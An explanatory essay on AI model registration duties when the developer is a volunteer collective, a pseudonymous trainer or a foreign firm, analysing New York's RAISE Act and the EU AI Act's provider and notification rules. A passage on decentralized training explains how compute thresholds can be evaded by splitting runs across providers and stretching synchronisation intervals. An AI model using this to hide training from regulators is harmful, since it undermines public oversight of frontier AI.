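# AI model registration when the developer is a collective, anonymous or abroad

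## What a registration duty assumes about the developer

An AI model registry is a public authority's database of AI models and the people or companies behind them. A registration duty legally requires whoever develops a model above a certain size to identify themselves to the authority and report a set list of facts about the model. Governments have long run similar registries for companies, medicines, chemicals and nuclear material, but the duty is recent for AI models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois had enacted oversight laws for the most capable models by October 2026. New York opened a filing portal the following month, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

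A registration duty needs a filer, the person or body that must register the model and answer for the accuracy of the registration. Most large models have an obvious filer, a company with an office and a legal department. Some do not, which matters because of what a filer has to report.

### Training, weights and compute

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units. What it can do depends on its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the units. During training, software runs an enormous body of examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a first stage, pre-training, that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Different developers sometimes carry out different stages, so more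 than one party could count as the developer of even an ordinary commercial model.

Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run and modify the model. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legislators use it as a threshold because it is a rough proxy for what a model can do. The standard estimate is

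training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights that training adjusts (the parameters) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut training text. For models that use only part of the network on each token, N counts only the active part. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula to three models of 8 billion parameters each. One trained on 1 trillion tokens and comes out at 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Another, with 15 trillion tokens, reaches 7.2 × 10²³, and the last, with 36 trillion, reaches 1.7 × 10²⁴. Three models of the same size therefore differ 36-fold in training compute. An official who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but the weights do not reveal how many tokens went into them. For that the authority depends on whoever ran the training.

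### What a registry records and why governments want one

The modern proposal dates from July 2023, four months after GPT-4 appeared. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) objected that policymakers knew only what AI companies had chosen to disclose. They proposed that developers of models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4 file a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the model or the data. Deploying or using an unregistered large model would be unlawful.

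A year later, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, turned the idea into a detailed design. Its example thresholds cover any model trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP or on at least 10¹⁴ tokens, or with at least 10¹² active parameters. For models trained mainly on data from high-risk fields such as biology, the compute threshold falls to 10²³ FLOP. The developer would register the model before public release and review the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the model's size, compute, data, architecture and hardware, the security around its weights, the results of any safety tests, and the plans for monitoring it in use.

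These proposals went well beyond the rules in place at the time. China's algorithm registry, announced in 2021, collected each provider's name, the field of application and a self-assessment. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the US government of models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

McKernon and colleagues want a registry partly so that officials can follow the technology and build their own expertise, and partly so that legislators can write later rules for specific kinds of model. Most importantly here, a registry would also identify who can accept legal papers for an AI developer, just as a company names an agent to accept them when it registers as a corporation. Delivering those papers is how a lawsuit or an enforcement action begins. Under the paper's recommendations, developers of qualifying models therefore "must have a legally recognizable entity",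 with a legal name, a registration or tax number, a registered address and an emergency contact. A group of volunteers would have to incorporate before it could comply.

The proposed penalties also largely assume that the developer sells something. McKernon and colleagues suggest fines set as a percentage of annual turnover, which would have little effect on a developer that sells nothing, though they also allow for a fixed daily fine. They rely more on requiring businesses to check that the models they use are on the registry. Unregistered developers would then lose sales, but that matters mainly to developers who want sales.

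Hadfield and colleagues also saw value in refusals to register, because scrupulous developers would register and law enforcement could look more closely at those who didn't. The inference that an unregistered developer warrants scrutiny is sound when the developer is a company that could have filed and chose not to, but much weaker when nobody was in a position to file for the model.

Running a registry is harder than legislating one, even when the filer cooperates. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), a law review article, points out that an agency needs some expertise to know what to ask for and significant resources to check the answers. The article makes this point about disclosure, which it distinguishes from registration because disclosure informs the public and registration informs the government. The difficulty is the same for both, and it grows when the agency cannot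 send someone to inspect the records.

### Registration, licensing and the power to stop a model

A developer under a registration duty can proceed once it has reported, whereas under a licensing scheme it must wait for permission, which the authority can refuse or later withdraw. Licensing therefore requires much more from the state. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* mentions a dedicated agency, along with clear eligibility criteria or standards for testing models before release, and says these would take months if not years to establish. McKernon and colleagues left licensing out of their registry because they considered methods for testing AI safety still immature.

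The US government has so far not required licences for AI models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes a clause of the June 2026 executive order under which nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. By September, some senators were considering a further step. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters account of a draft that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. Recall goes further still, since it means getting back a model that is already in use.

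Registration can closely resemble licensing. Hadfield and colleagues would punish deceptive filings with at least de-registration, and would forbid anyone to use an unregistered model. De-registration would therefore work much like losing a licence, although developers would not have to pass a test to register.

### Four conditions and two gaps

Registration, licensing and recall orders all work by telling someone what to do. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (2026), Botao Hu and Helena Rong call this "normative address", meaning that an authority communicates a rule to a party that can understand it and act on it. They argue that it depends on four conditions.

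Identifiability means that the authority can contact, instruct or sanction a person or organisation over the system's behaviour. Detectability means that the authority can observe whether that party complies. Jurisdiction means that the authority has legitimate power over the party. Responsiveness means that the party can understand the rule and carry it out, and that doing so is enough to change what the AI system does.

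Hu and Rong derive two kinds of failure from these conditions. An accountability gap exists where no responsible party can be identified. Suppose someone using a pseudonym modifies an open-weight model and runs it as an autonomous agent on computers rented through an open market. The agent may be easy to switch off, but the authority has nobody to hold responsible. An incapacitation gap exists where the responsible party is known but cannot change or stop the system. For example, a well-known company might discover a dangerous flaw in a model after publishing its weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that open-weight models cannot be recalled once released. Hu and Rong's own example is Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that kept running after a court sent its co-founder to prison.

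In their view, either gap is enough to defeat governance by normative address. That is plainly right for recall and largely right for licensing, since withdrawing a licence achieves little when thousands of strangers hold copies of the model. But the claim is too strong for registration. A registration duty requires a true and complete filing, which the developer can supply whether or not it still controls the model. The company with the flawed open-weight release can no longer retrieve its weights, but it still knows its address, the number of training tokens and the results of its safety tests. Registration needs only one of the two parts of responsiveness, the ability to carry out the instruction.

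The incapacitation gap makes a registry less useful, though the authority would still know who made the model and how. An entry for an open-weight model goes out of date as others modify their copies, and the original developer may know nothing of the changes. De-registration has much less effect on a model that people can run on their own machines. Some of the later measures that McKernon and colleagues hope a registry will support, such as mandatory off-switches, would come too late for weights already in circulation.

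The accountability gap does far more damage, because a model can't be registered if there is no one to file. Hu and Rong pay less attention to a related problem, which is that a party may be easy to find and willing to help but not know the facts. If the only person officials can reach never learned how much data went into the model, that person cannot honestly complete the form. Registration therefore requires a filer who can be found and who knows the facts.

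### Three kinds of hard case

A developer may train a model alone and publish the weights under a pseudonym, a stable name with no public link to a legal identity. This person may know every fact that the registry requires and may even answer messages, but does not meet the condition of being identifiable. Jurisdiction also becomes uncertain, since the authority may not know which country the person lives in. Hu and Rong mention that courts have experimented with serving legal papers on anonymous blockchain users by sending them a digital token. The papers may well reach the user, but the court still does not know against whom to enforce its judgment.

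A developer abroad can be identified, since it has a name, an address and complete records, and anyone can look up its directors. The problem is jurisdiction, because the developer may deny that the law applies to it, or the authority may have no practical way to compel an answer. Development can also move to another country in response to a rule, as Bitcoin mining did after China banned it in 2021.

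A collective's work belongs to many people at once. Every member may be known by name and live within the authority's territory, yet none of them is "the developer" in the sense that a registration form requires. Identifiability fails because the law does not specify which member must file. Responsiveness can also fail if each member knows only part of what happened.

Hu and Rong separate their accountability gap from the older "problem of many hands", in which people are present but responsibility is hard to divide among them. The distinction is useful for registration because a law can address the older problem by making one member file and requiring the others to supply information, but it cannot do this for a collective whose members are unknown. Such a collective combines the difficulties of pseudonymity and joint work.

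In any of these cases, officials may be unable to tell whether a model has to be registered. They will notice a popular open-weight release whoever made it, but they may not know whether its training compute crossed the legal threshold.

### Distributed and decentralized training

Until recently a collective had little chance of training a large model, because the chips had to exchange data constantly over very fast connections inside one building. In the usual method, data parallelism, copies of the model train simultaneously on different portions of the data and then synchronise their weights. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that newer algorithms cut this communication, often by as much as a factor of 500, making training possible over ordinary internet connections. By then, startups had used these algorithms to pre-train models of about 10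 billion parameters on chips spread across continents.

Policy discussions often run two different arrangements together here. Kryś and colleagues reserve *distributed* training for runs that use several distant sites under one central organisation. *Decentralized* training, in their definition, draws on computers from a community and has no central coordinator. They also sort training runs by the number of contributing parties and the number of locations:

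| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised: xAI's Grok 3 | Distributed: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
| Many parties | Hypothetical, no known example | Decentralized: INTELLECT-1 |

Moving from left to right along the top row of the grid makes no difference to a registry, which can contact OpenAI as easily when it uses five data centres as when it uses one. Problems may start in the bottom row, where the grid and the definition do not quite agree. INTELLECT-1 is in the decentralized corner because it had many contributors, but the startup Prime Intellect organised the run and could have registered it. Kryś and colleagues say that no training protocol had become fully decentralized by mid-2025, while Hu and Rong, writing ten months later, place Prime Intellect at the "fully decentralized" end of their own scale. The stricter definition is the better guide for registration,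 because what matters is whether there is a coordinator, meaning a party that chooses the model design, the data and the schedule, or that runs the software selecting contributions.

Kryś and colleagues describe two arrangements in which such a party can still exist. Somebody may operate a single server through which the copies synchronise, or an organisation may assign work to the machines and monitor them. A true peer-to-peer network would have neither. Newcomers could join without approval, other machines would verify their work by cryptographic proof, and the run would continue if any one participant left. Each contributor would know only about its own portion of the data, so unless the software kept a common record, nobody could supply D, the total amount of training data, for the compute formula.

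The same algorithms make a threshold easier to evade. A developer can split one training run into smaller jobs at different cloud companies, each of which sees only its own share. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a RAND model in which the 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory pass as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. Synchronisation traffic might reveal that the jobs are connected, but INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues think developers could stretch the interval further to hide the pattern.

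Compute is still just as important, and Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep training the most advanced models. The amount of decentralized training a registry would have to handle depends heavily on its threshold. By the 6 × N × D estimate, a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 1,700 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, about 46 times as many as the largest training set in the *UberWeb* comparison above. It would need only 1.7 trillion tokens to reach the 10²³ FLOP threshold that McKernon and colleagues suggest for biology and other high-risk fields.

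## New York's filing duty and a collective with no owners or revenue

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) uses the higher of those thresholds, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment defcined large developers by revenue instead of compute. This change matters most to a group that uses a lot of computing power but has no revenue.

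### What a developer has to file

The registration duty is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Under its first clause, no "large frontier developer" may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must also pay a share of what the oversight costs the state. The statement goes to an office within the Department of Financial Services, New York's banking and insurance regulator, and has to give:

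- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York
- its owners, which for a privately held company means everyone who has 5% or more or had it in the past five years, and for a publicly traded company only those with 50% or more
- the names and contact details of three people, the first of whom must receive official inquiries.

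The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of developers that have filed, without their contact details. After notice and a hearing, it can charge a developer $1,000 for each day that a filing is missing or false information stays uncorrected, plus any unpaid share of the costs. A full year of daily penalties is $365,000, about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file. The attorney general can seek more. Wiley Rein reads the Act's general penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as covering a missing disclosure statement.

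Nothing on the list concerns the model. The statute does not require a developer to report parameters, tokens or compute, though the office may ask for further information. New York will therefore have a register of developers, with far less information than McKernon and colleagues proposed. Members of a collective who each know only their own portion of the training data could still complete the form, but they would have more trouble with the lines for owners and a principal place of business.

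### When a group counts as a developer

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* can cover a collective that has not incorporated. It defines a "frontier developer" as any person who has trained a frontier model or initiated its training, and "person" includes companies, associations, committees and any "group of persons acting in concert". McKernon and colleagues, by contrast, wanted developers to form a legal entity before they registered.

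The Act does not define "acting in concert". People who agree on a design, pool their computers and publish the result under a shared name would very likely qualify. The answer is less clear for strangers who each run a program for payment and never communicate with one another.

The word "initiated" offers another way to identify a responsible party, since whoever started the run might be a frontier developer on their own. But under the definition, that person must also have used, or intend to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A coordinator could argue that the contributors used the compute and that the coordinator only told their machines what to do.

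### Two hundred contributors and no revenue

Suppose 200 people and small organisations contribute equally to training a language model over the internet. The model has a trillion active parameters and they train it on 33 trillion tokens, so the 6 × N × D estimate gives about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the threshold. The group has no company behind it, earns nothing and publishes the weights for free. Several of the contributors live in New York.

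If a chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to run, the group would need about 139 million chip-hours, at a cost of roughly $280 million. Each contributor would have to run about 80 chips continuously for a year. Covenant-72B, whose training was open to anyone who chose to join, has 72 billion parameters. A model of that size would need to train on about 230 trillion tokens to cross New York's threshold.

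Each of the 200 contributors supplies only 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1% of the threshold, so none is a frontier developer individually. The group is a frontier developer when treated as a single "person". The Act applies because part of the development happens in New York. If one contributor were an accredited New York university doing academic research, the Act would exempt the university but not the other 199 contributors.

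The group still does not have to file. To be a large frontier developer, it must have had, together with its affiliates, gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, and the group had no revenue. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it. A wealthy contributor's revenue therefore counts only if the contributor controls the group, and none of the 200 equal members does. If a company with $600 million in revenue directed the run while the others lent it their machines, the company's revenue would count and someone would have to file.

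The ownership rules would reveal little even if the group earned enough to qualify. They apply to privately held and publicly traded companies, and the group is neither. If officials treated the contributors as owners anyway, each would hold 0.5%, and a private company must name only owners who hold at least 5%.

Some of the Act's other duties do apply to the group:

| Duty under the RAISE Act | The collective | A company with over $500 million in revenue |
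|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a model | Yes | Yes, with risk assessments |
| Provide a way for people to make contact | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
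| File a disclosure statement and share the office's costs | No | Yes |

The transparency report is easy to produce. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, so the report is due by the day of release. It gives the developer's website, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers can put all this in a model card, the description that usually accompanies a release. The report must also give a way to contact the developer, which could be an email address. None of this requires a name, so the group could comply in full without officials learning who its members are.

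Incident reporting is harder for a collective. A critical safety incident includes a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one of several listed causes, such as help with making a biological weapon. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If death or serious injury is imminent, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Act does not specify whether one member's knowledge counts as the knowledge of a group of 200, or which member must then report to the office. Once the weights are public, the members may never hear of an incident.

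The Act also sets no penalty for a collective that ignores these duties. Section 1427 lets the attorney general seek civil penalties where "a large frontier developer" fails to publish a document, report an incident or follow its own plan, or makes a forbidden statement. The law firm Davis Polk also describes the enforcement powers of both the attorney general and the new office as applying to large frontier developers. The wording of section 1427 does not support Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which lists the penalties among the provisions that apply to every frontier developer. The Act leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the attorney general might find another basis for a case. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

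The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) compares California's SB 53 with New York's law. Both laws have thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million, so the collective would escape SB 53's heavier duties too. California allows 15 days for incident reports, while New York allows 72 hours, and California has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement.

### The undefined "large frontier model"

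The collective might still be subject to the $1,000 daily penalty because of one phrase in section 1428. The penalty clause applies if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure. The Act defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but not "large frontier model". If "large" describes the model, the developer's revenue is irrelevant. The collective could then owe the penalty, and so could a company that only runs the collective's model for customers.

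The narrower reading, in which the phrase means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, is more convincing. The clause penalises the lack of a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. The Act also doesn't say at what size a frontier model becomes large, so under the broader reading nobody could tell when the penalty applied. The phrase is probably a drafting error. The clause also, oddly, covers activity "in part" in New York, while the main prohibition covers activity "in whole or in part".

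The office could clear this up by regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that New York, unlike California, gave its regulator broad rulemaking power. The office may also consider additional reporting requirements. The Act does not expressly limit these to large developers, so the office might be able to ask smaller frontier developers for a named contact. A rule extending section 1428 itself to developers without revenue would be much harder to defend, because the legislature wrote the $500 million test into the statute.

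The department does not appear to have published any draft rules by early December 2026. The new office made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026), and is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

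### Federal challenges

The federal government could still displace the Act. An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws likely targets. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a federal lawsuit against the RAISE Act. In June, the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states had kept legislating.

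The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, is the more direct threat. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the RAISE Act among the laws that the bill's preemption clause targets. The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for independent auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. It would also create a federal registry, but only for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and the example collective meets neither condition.

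### Should the size of the developer decide?

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes a serious argument for regulating large companies instead of individual models. It begins with the weaknesses of compute thresholds. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that California was then considering. Compute is also hard to count. Legislators have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing that produces artificial training data, and two states could decide differently about the same model.

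Ball and Ramakrishnan add that many risks come from how a company operates. It may protect its algorithms poorly or fail to vet employees who could sabotage its systems, and rules about individual models would miss both problems. A company's spending is also easier for officials to track than the technology, and it changes less from year to year. Their sample law covers any "individual or entity" that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They see excluding smaller developers as an advantage because it spares startups the burden and lets regulators concentrate on the five to ten American firms that they say build frontier systems.

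New York adopted only half of this approach. A developer has to file only if it meets both a compute test and a revenue test, so compute still has to be counted, which remains difficult. It is harder for a collective because members may drop out partway through or repeat one another's work to check it.

One objection is that a size test exempts collectives by design. The 200 contributors do not have to file because of their finances, while a company with $600 million in revenue would have to file for an identical model. The European Union's thresholds do not draw this distinction because they depend on compute, not revenue.

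Frontier models are so expensive that their developers are generally large, which is one defense of size tests. But o1-mini weakens that defense, as well as the case for compute thresholds. Although a large company built it, a small model that capable suggests that a smaller developer might eventually build one too. The point about company operations is also weaker for a collective. Once the collective has published its weights and dispersed, officials have no continuing business to supervise and can examine only the model.

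The argument for sparing small developers the burden is weakest for the filing itself, since a small developer could name three contacts in an afternoon. New York could have limited the expensive obligations (the risk plan, the regular summaries and the share of the office's costs) to large companies while asking every frontier developer for a name and an address. The collective in the example would then have had to appoint someone to answer official letters, although a group whose members were unknown could still have ignored the request.

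New York legislators have since proposed measuring a developer's size by spending instead of revenue. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a bill from late October that would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, partly to reach well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. Spending is a better test than revenue for a laboratory that has raised billions and sold nothing. The bill would not cover the 200 contributors, because their computing costs of about $280 million are well under the threshold even if officials combine them.

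## The European Union's rule for models built by a consortium

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test. A developer's duties depend on the model and on who made it available in the EU, so the 200 contributors who had nothing to file in New York could still have to file in Brussels. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive body, sets out who it considers the developer when many people build a model together. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

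### When a developer must notify the Commission

The relevant part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's working test is whether a model took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is still not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model below the compute threshold might count as general-purpose.

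The Commission's April 2025 draft set the compute threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission raised it to 10²³ FLOP because several of its example models below that level came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. Of the three 8-billion-parameter models in the *UberWeb* comparison, only the one trained on 1 trillion tokens falls below the final threshold.

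The duties belong to the model's provider. Article 3(3) defines a provider as an individual, company, public authority or "other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even if it gives the model away. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, and the Commission's examples include uploading it to a public repository for download.

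Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, but they give it to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, only when the office asks. The Act's registration duty starts at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. At that threshold, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. In the notification, the provider states the training compute to two significant figures, with a permitted error of 30%, and explains how it made the estimate.

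The European Commission also expects smaller providers that have not signed its voluntary Code of Practice to report how they comply with the Act. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers or their representatives submit these reports and the notifications through EU SEND, a secure online platform.

The European threshold for notification is 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of New York's. The 200 contributors' model, at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is at 20 times the European threshold. A model with 72 billion parameters would cross that threshold after training on about 23 trillion tokens.

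A provider can argue in its notification that the model does not pose systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the provider never notifies the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider. The Commission can therefore classify a model that nobody has claimed, but someone must still do the safety work that the classification requires.

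### Counting the compute of a joint run

The Commission wants providers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins. It relies on a statement in the Act's preamble that developers plan training carefully and allocate computing power in advance. This fairly describes a company that has reserved a data centre, but the organisers of a run that anyone may join don't know how many people will take part or for how long. They would have to keep a running total of compute and notify the Commission when it became clear that the model would cross the threshold.

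If developers combine the weights of several models, the Commission adds up the compute that went into all of them, so splitting the work between groups does not avoid the threshold. Twenty groups that each used 6 × 10²³ FLOP and then merged their models would have a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would need to notify the Commission.

It is less clear how to count contributions that the training software rejects. Suppose volunteers perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work and the software uses half of it. The model is over the threshold if all the work counts and well under it if only the accepted half does. The Commission counts computing that produced artificial training data even if the developer discarded most of the data, because producing it all was necessary to select the best. But it does not count failed experiments that improved the model only through what people learned from them. Rejected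 contributions look more like the discarded data when the software chooses the best of many good updates. The case for leaving out rejected work is stronger when the software screens out faulty or dishonest contributions.

### Who counts as the provider

The guidelines give the example of a model that several people or organisations build for a collaboration or consortium, which then releases it. In that case "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider", although "the collaborative or the consortium might be the provider" instead. Officials must decide case by case. The guidelines do not define "coordinator" or explain when the collaboration or consortium itself would be the provider.

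In other examples from the guidelines, a company that commissions a model from a contractor and releases it is the provider, and the contractor is not. If a developer uploads a model to a repository that someone else hosts, the developer is the provider, not the host. Both examples follow from Article 3(3), which requires the provider to have developed the model, or had it developed, and to have released it under its own name. In a joint project, different people may develop and release the model.

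Suppose six universities sign a contract to train a model together, and one of them manages the work and publishes the weights. That university, the coordinator, is almost certainly the provider. If the six instead set up an association and published the model under its name, the association would better fit the definition of provider in Article 3(3). Either way, the Commission has someone to contact, and the contract can require each member to hand over its records of data and compute.

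The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) concludes that whether the coordinator or the consortium is the provider depends on "the facts and contractual arrangements". This reading is sensible, although the Commission's example does not mention contracts. A consortium probably could not avoid a provider's obligations by naming as coordinator a member that had done nothing, because the Commission has reserved the right to look at each case.

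In a volunteer group with a known organiser, a researcher chooses the data and the model design, recruits volunteers online and uploads the weights under the project's name. The researcher is the coordinator, and the Act allows an individual to be a provider. The researcher knows the number of parameters and tokens, so could estimate the compute without inspecting the volunteers' machines. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the researcher would have to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. One volunteer probably could not do all that, though the notification would be manageable.

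The organiser might reply that the group is the provider because it counts as an "other body". A group with a name, a way of making decisions and a shared account could reasonably claim to be one. New York's law is clearer because it expressly covers a "group of persons acting in concert". If the Commission accepted the argument, it would still have to decide which member to contact and whose money could pay a fine.

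The organiser has a stronger argument that there is no provider at all. Under the Act, a model is on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". Free supply can count as commercial, but volunteers who sell nothing and have no business to promote can plausibly say that their activity is not. They have some support from the Commission, which treated research non-profits as outside the Act's main target when it explained why it raised the lower threshold.

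The guidelines, however, contain no general exemption for non-profits, and the Commission's repository example does not depend on why the developer uploaded the model. Exempting all volunteer work would also leave even a very powerful model outside the rules because its makers were not in business. The guidelines do not settle whether volunteer work is exempt, and a court may eventually have to decide.

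In a fully decentralized run, strangers share a program that no person or organisation controls. Kryś and colleagues had not yet found such a run in practice. The rule does not settle who the provider would be. With no coordinator, the only candidate left in the Commission's example is the collaboration itself, but people who share only a program barely amount to a "body". Even if they did, the Commission would have no address at which to contact it.

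Individual participants do not fit the definition either. The definition requires one person or body that developed the model, or had it developed, and also made it available, and there may be no such person or body here. The programmer who wrote the software may have had no part in the decision to train this model. Each contributor developed a small part of the model and may never have published anything. Someone who copies the finished weights to a repository has made them available, but did not develop them or have them developed.

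In practice, it is hard to tell a volunteer group from a training run that nobody owns. One person might write the training code while a second runs the server and a third uploads the result. Each could reasonably be called the coordinator, and each could say that the role belongs to one of the others. Covenant-72B, which anyone could help to train, is a real model on which to test the rule.

### What open-source developers do not have to do

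The Act exempts developers from some duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

| Duty of the provider | Below 10²⁵ FLOP, not open source | Below 10²⁵ FLOP, open source | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, open source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
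| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission of the model | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

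The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and the duties in the last column then apply.

The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, or if users need a separate licence once they have more than a set number of customers. The developer also must not charge for the model. Offering it only on a website with paid advertising counts as charging, and requiring users to hand over personal data usually does too. A collective could still fund itself by selling optional support and keep the exemption.

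The argument for the exemption is that an open release already makes the model transparent, and that open models help research and the European economy. The Commission accepts that openness reveals little about training data, so the copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory. But published weights don't reveal the training compute either. The exemption depends on that compute staying below 10²⁵ FLOP, yet it removes the duty to keep the documentation that would show the amount used. For a model near the threshold, the Commission may have to rely on the developer's own estimate, which it can't get if it can't find the developer.

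### Representatives for developers outside the EU

A provider based outside the EU has the same duties under the Act as one based inside it once it places a model on the EU market. Before doing so, it must appoint an authorised representative in the EU under Article 54. Friedl (2025) describes this as an established mechanism that the EU already uses in its rules on data protection, online services and medical devices.

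Article 54, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, requires the provider to appoint its representative by written mandate. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties. It keeps a copy of the documentation and the provider's contact details for ten years, and supplies both to the AI Office on request. The mandate must also let the authorities deal with the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider". The representative therefore provides an address within the authorities' reach and a set of records, two of the things a registry needs.

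The authorised representative does not take over the provider's responsibility, and Article 54 does not make it pay the provider's fines. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why, so the office loses its contact inside the EU just as it learns about the problem.

EU-based providers don't need a representative, and neither do open-source providers below the systemic-risk level. The open-source exemption covers many of the developers a regulator would find hardest to reach, such as a volunteer group abroad that publishes its weights for free. Article 54 depends on where the provider is established, which can be unclear for a collective. If the coordinator is the provider, the relevant location is the coordinator's. If the provider is the group itself, with members in 30 countries and no headquarters, neither Article 54 nor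 the guidelines specify where it is established.

A provider that fails to appoint a representative is in breach of the Act, and the Commission has to use its general enforcement powers. Article 54 does not empower the Commission to choose a representative itself, and the role does not pass automatically to anyone else, such as the host of the weights.

### Enforcement since August 2026

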